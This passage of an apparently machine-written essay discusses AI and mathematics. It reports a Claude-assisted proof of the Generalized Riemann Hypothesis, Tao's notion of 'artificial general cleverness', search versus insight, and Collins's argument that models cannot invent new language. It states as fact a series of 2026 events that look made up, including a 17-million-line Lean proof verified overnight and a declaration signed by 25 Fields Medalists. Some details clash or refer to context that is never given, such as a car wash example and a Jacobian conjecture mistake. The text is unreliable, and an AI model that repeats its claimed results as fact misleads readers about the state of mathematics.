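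Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simpler problem and steering the work towards a similar situation, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For a sum of length *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. The announcement's timeline begins with a related result that OpenAI published on October 6. The proof therefore drew on Stepanov's method, OpenAI's result and Alpöge's judgement as well as Claude's suggestions. Alpöge works for Anthropic and took part in the discovery, so the full record of the conversations would also be useful.

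The proof is correct. Alpöge wrote it in about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that two independent checking programs had accepted it by the next day. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version with 300,000 lines in its readable edition and 76,000 in its compact one. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and the proof is not simply a huge list of separate cases.

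People do not yet understand Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis well. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI, rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that leaves one essential bound unproved. The Clay Mathematics Institute will not pay its million-dollar prize until mathematicians understand the proof, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding is the main purpose of academic mathematics, and that without it people can't work out which answers they need.

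Whether a model understands a proof it found is a separate question from whether people understand it, since a simple search program can find a proof that everybody can follow, while an expert's proof may be one that nobody else can.

### General cleverness

In December 2025, before any of these results, Tao wrote on Mastodon that current tools were probably not close to true artificial general intelligence, but were acquiring "artificial general cleverness", or skill at solving hard problems by ad hoc means. A clever system may rely on chance, raw computing power or tricks from its training data, and it may often be wrong. It can still solve more and more problems if strict checking filters out its failures. Tao compares the disappointment of learning how such a system works to that of learning how a magician did a trick. Cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in people, but Tao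 thinks they are much less closely linked in AI. This would help explain why Chilson and Schwitzgebel find AI's intelligence strange.

Tao's later remarks show how quickly the evidence changed. Williams reports that in March 2026 Tao said the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two unconnected areas. In September, Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists signed a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which says that language models can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. But according to the neuroscientist Tony Zador in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Tao still thought in October that the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later.

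The forecast was wrong, but "cleverness" may still be the right word. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. That leaves Tao's other possibility, a new connection between two areas. A model could find one by seeing why the areas fit together, which would show understanding, or by trying many combinations until one passed the checks, which would show only cleverness in Tao's sense.

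### Insight or search

A system that guesses poorly can still solve problems if a checker tests its guesses. Suppose each attempt at a proof has one chance in a thousand of being right. A system that makes 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once, because the chance of failing every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00005. On average it will produce ten right proofs and 9,990 wrong ones, which are of little use without a checker to pick out the ten.

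Long proofs are much harder to find this way. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. Lean can reject a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. The system therefore needs a way to judge which steps are promising. It might do this by understanding the problem, or by following patterns it learned from published proofs.

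Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching far more deeply than a person could. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the event to Move 37, a surprising move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Yates is describing the shock to mathematicians, but AlphaGo is probably also closer than Deep Blue to Claude's method. AlphaGo searched too, but it used trained networks to judge which moves were worth considering.

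Zador also measured how widely five proofs range over mathematics, two of them found with AI and three by people. A program sorted the proofs' steps into 35 fields. The Riemann proof's steps were spread as widely as if divided evenly among 12 fields, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five. The sorting was rough because it relied on file names and the names of results, and there is no human proof of the same theorem for comparison. Breadth also fits both explanations, since a proof could cross many fields through either a wide search or a deep grasp of how the fields connect.

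Search works best on problems where a program can score every attempt. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model write programs and keeps those that score well. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a team tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician on the team, said that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The system did better when the prompt included encouragement such as "You can do this", and nobody knows why. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that a similar system, in which a model proposes proofs and the proof checker Lean verifies them, solved nine open Erdős problems.

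The two explanations make different predictions:

| Change | Wide search | Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Allow far fewer attempts | Success falls sharply | Success falls only a little |
| Take away the checker | The model cannot pick out its right proofs | The model can usually tell which are right |
| Alter the problem slightly | The model has to start searching again | The model adapts the method, or says why it no longer works |
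| Ask for the main idea | The model lists the steps | The model gives an idea that works elsewhere |

Blind search could not have found the longer proofs of 2026, because there are too many possible routes, but the results don't show how good the models' judgement was. Claude's suggestion of √*X* lifts looks like insight, but to judge it we would need to know how many of its other suggestions failed. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results. Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company's model had worked on about 4,000 problems. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9 percent. That rate could come from a model that understands some problems and not others, or from one that makes many weak attempts at all of them. The companies could help settle this by publishing the failed attempts along with the proofs.

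Models have sometimes produced useful results while failing to solve a problem. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. In the attempt, it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent, drawing on decades of work by mathematicians. A system that only generated whole proofs and discarded the failed ones would not have produced this result. Claude, or the people working with it, must have recognised that part of the work was useful for a different problem.

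### A record set with an older technique

Sometimes people supply much of the insight. An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2, and number theorists look for solutions in which *x* and *y* are whole numbers or fractions. One solution is *x* = 3, *y* = 5. A standard procedure turns it into another, *x* = 1.29, *y* = 0.383, and then into infinitely many more. The rank of a curve, which is 1 in this case, is the number of independent solutions needed to generate the others in this way, apart from finitely many exceptions.

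Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. The searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta Magazine explains in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). The record is a real advance, but it is weak evidence that the models understand elliptic curves, because the technique came from a human mathematician.

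The searches also don't settle whether ranks have an upper limit. Each new record shows only that any limit must be at least that high. Proving that there is no limit would require an argument that covers infinitely many curves, so a longer list of curves would not be enough. A system could search for such an argument and check it in Lean.

### Tasks without a checker

If success depends on search with a checker, models should be much better at tasks where a program can check the answer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. Williams likewise suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

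The gap fits the search explanation, but training could cause it too. Developers can give a model much more practice on problems that a program can check. The model might then understand mathematics better than weddings for the same reason that a student does best in the subjects with the most feedback. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could take away the checker while a trained model works on new mathematics. If the model still succeeded, it would have learned something from the checker that it could use on its own.

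Everyday work in mathematics gives some idea of how reliable language models are without a formal check. The mathematician Najib Idrissi uses them to look for proofs, but writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that they still need considerable supervision. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find mistakes in a promising argument, then reads the argument critically. The models' objections are useful, but their agreement doesn't show that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent. If three models each missed a certain mistake 20 percent of the time, all three would miss it only 0.8 percent of the time if their errors were independent (0.2³ = 0.008), but 20 percent of the time if they always missed it together.

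A mistake that is easy to catch still gets through if nobody checks the answer. A person can see at once that walking to the car wash leaves the car at home, but nothing corrected the chatbots' answers before users read them.

Some of the most important tasks may still be testable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, wrote in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". Yudkowsky thinks this includes improving AI itself.

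### Harry Collins on inventing new language

The sociologist Harry Collins accepts that computers can solve mathematical problems but denies that this makes them scientists. *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* gives the example of BACON, a 1980s program credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, while Kepler also had to work out what counted as data and what was noise. Collins thinks computers do well in closed domains such as chess, mathematics and predicting the shapes of proteins, where the rules or the data are already fixed. At the frontier of science, researchers have to agree on what to look for and what counts as a result.

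Collins argues that scientists learn the language of their field by taking part in it, then develop it together to describe problems that nobody foresaw. English also develops through a group, with no one person controlling where it goes. Language models imitate members of such groups very well, but Collins says that the models do not really belong to them.

Claude's mistake about the Jacobian conjecture gives this argument some support. Mathematicians who followed the news knew within days that the conjecture was false, while Claude still called it an open problem. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it misses later results unless someone supplies them or it looks them up. But this limit comes from how people currently use the models, and developers could update them more often or have them search for recent work.

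Mathematics is also less closed than chess. The rules of proof are fixed, but mathematicians choose which objects to define and which questions to ask, and a good definition can change what the rest of the field works on. This suggests a test of Collins's claim within mathematics. A model would have helped develop the field's language if it introduced a concept that mathematicians found useful enough to name, teach and build on in problems the model had never worked on. Mathematicians can't yet apply this test to the early proofs because they are still working out which ideas in the Riemann proof are new.
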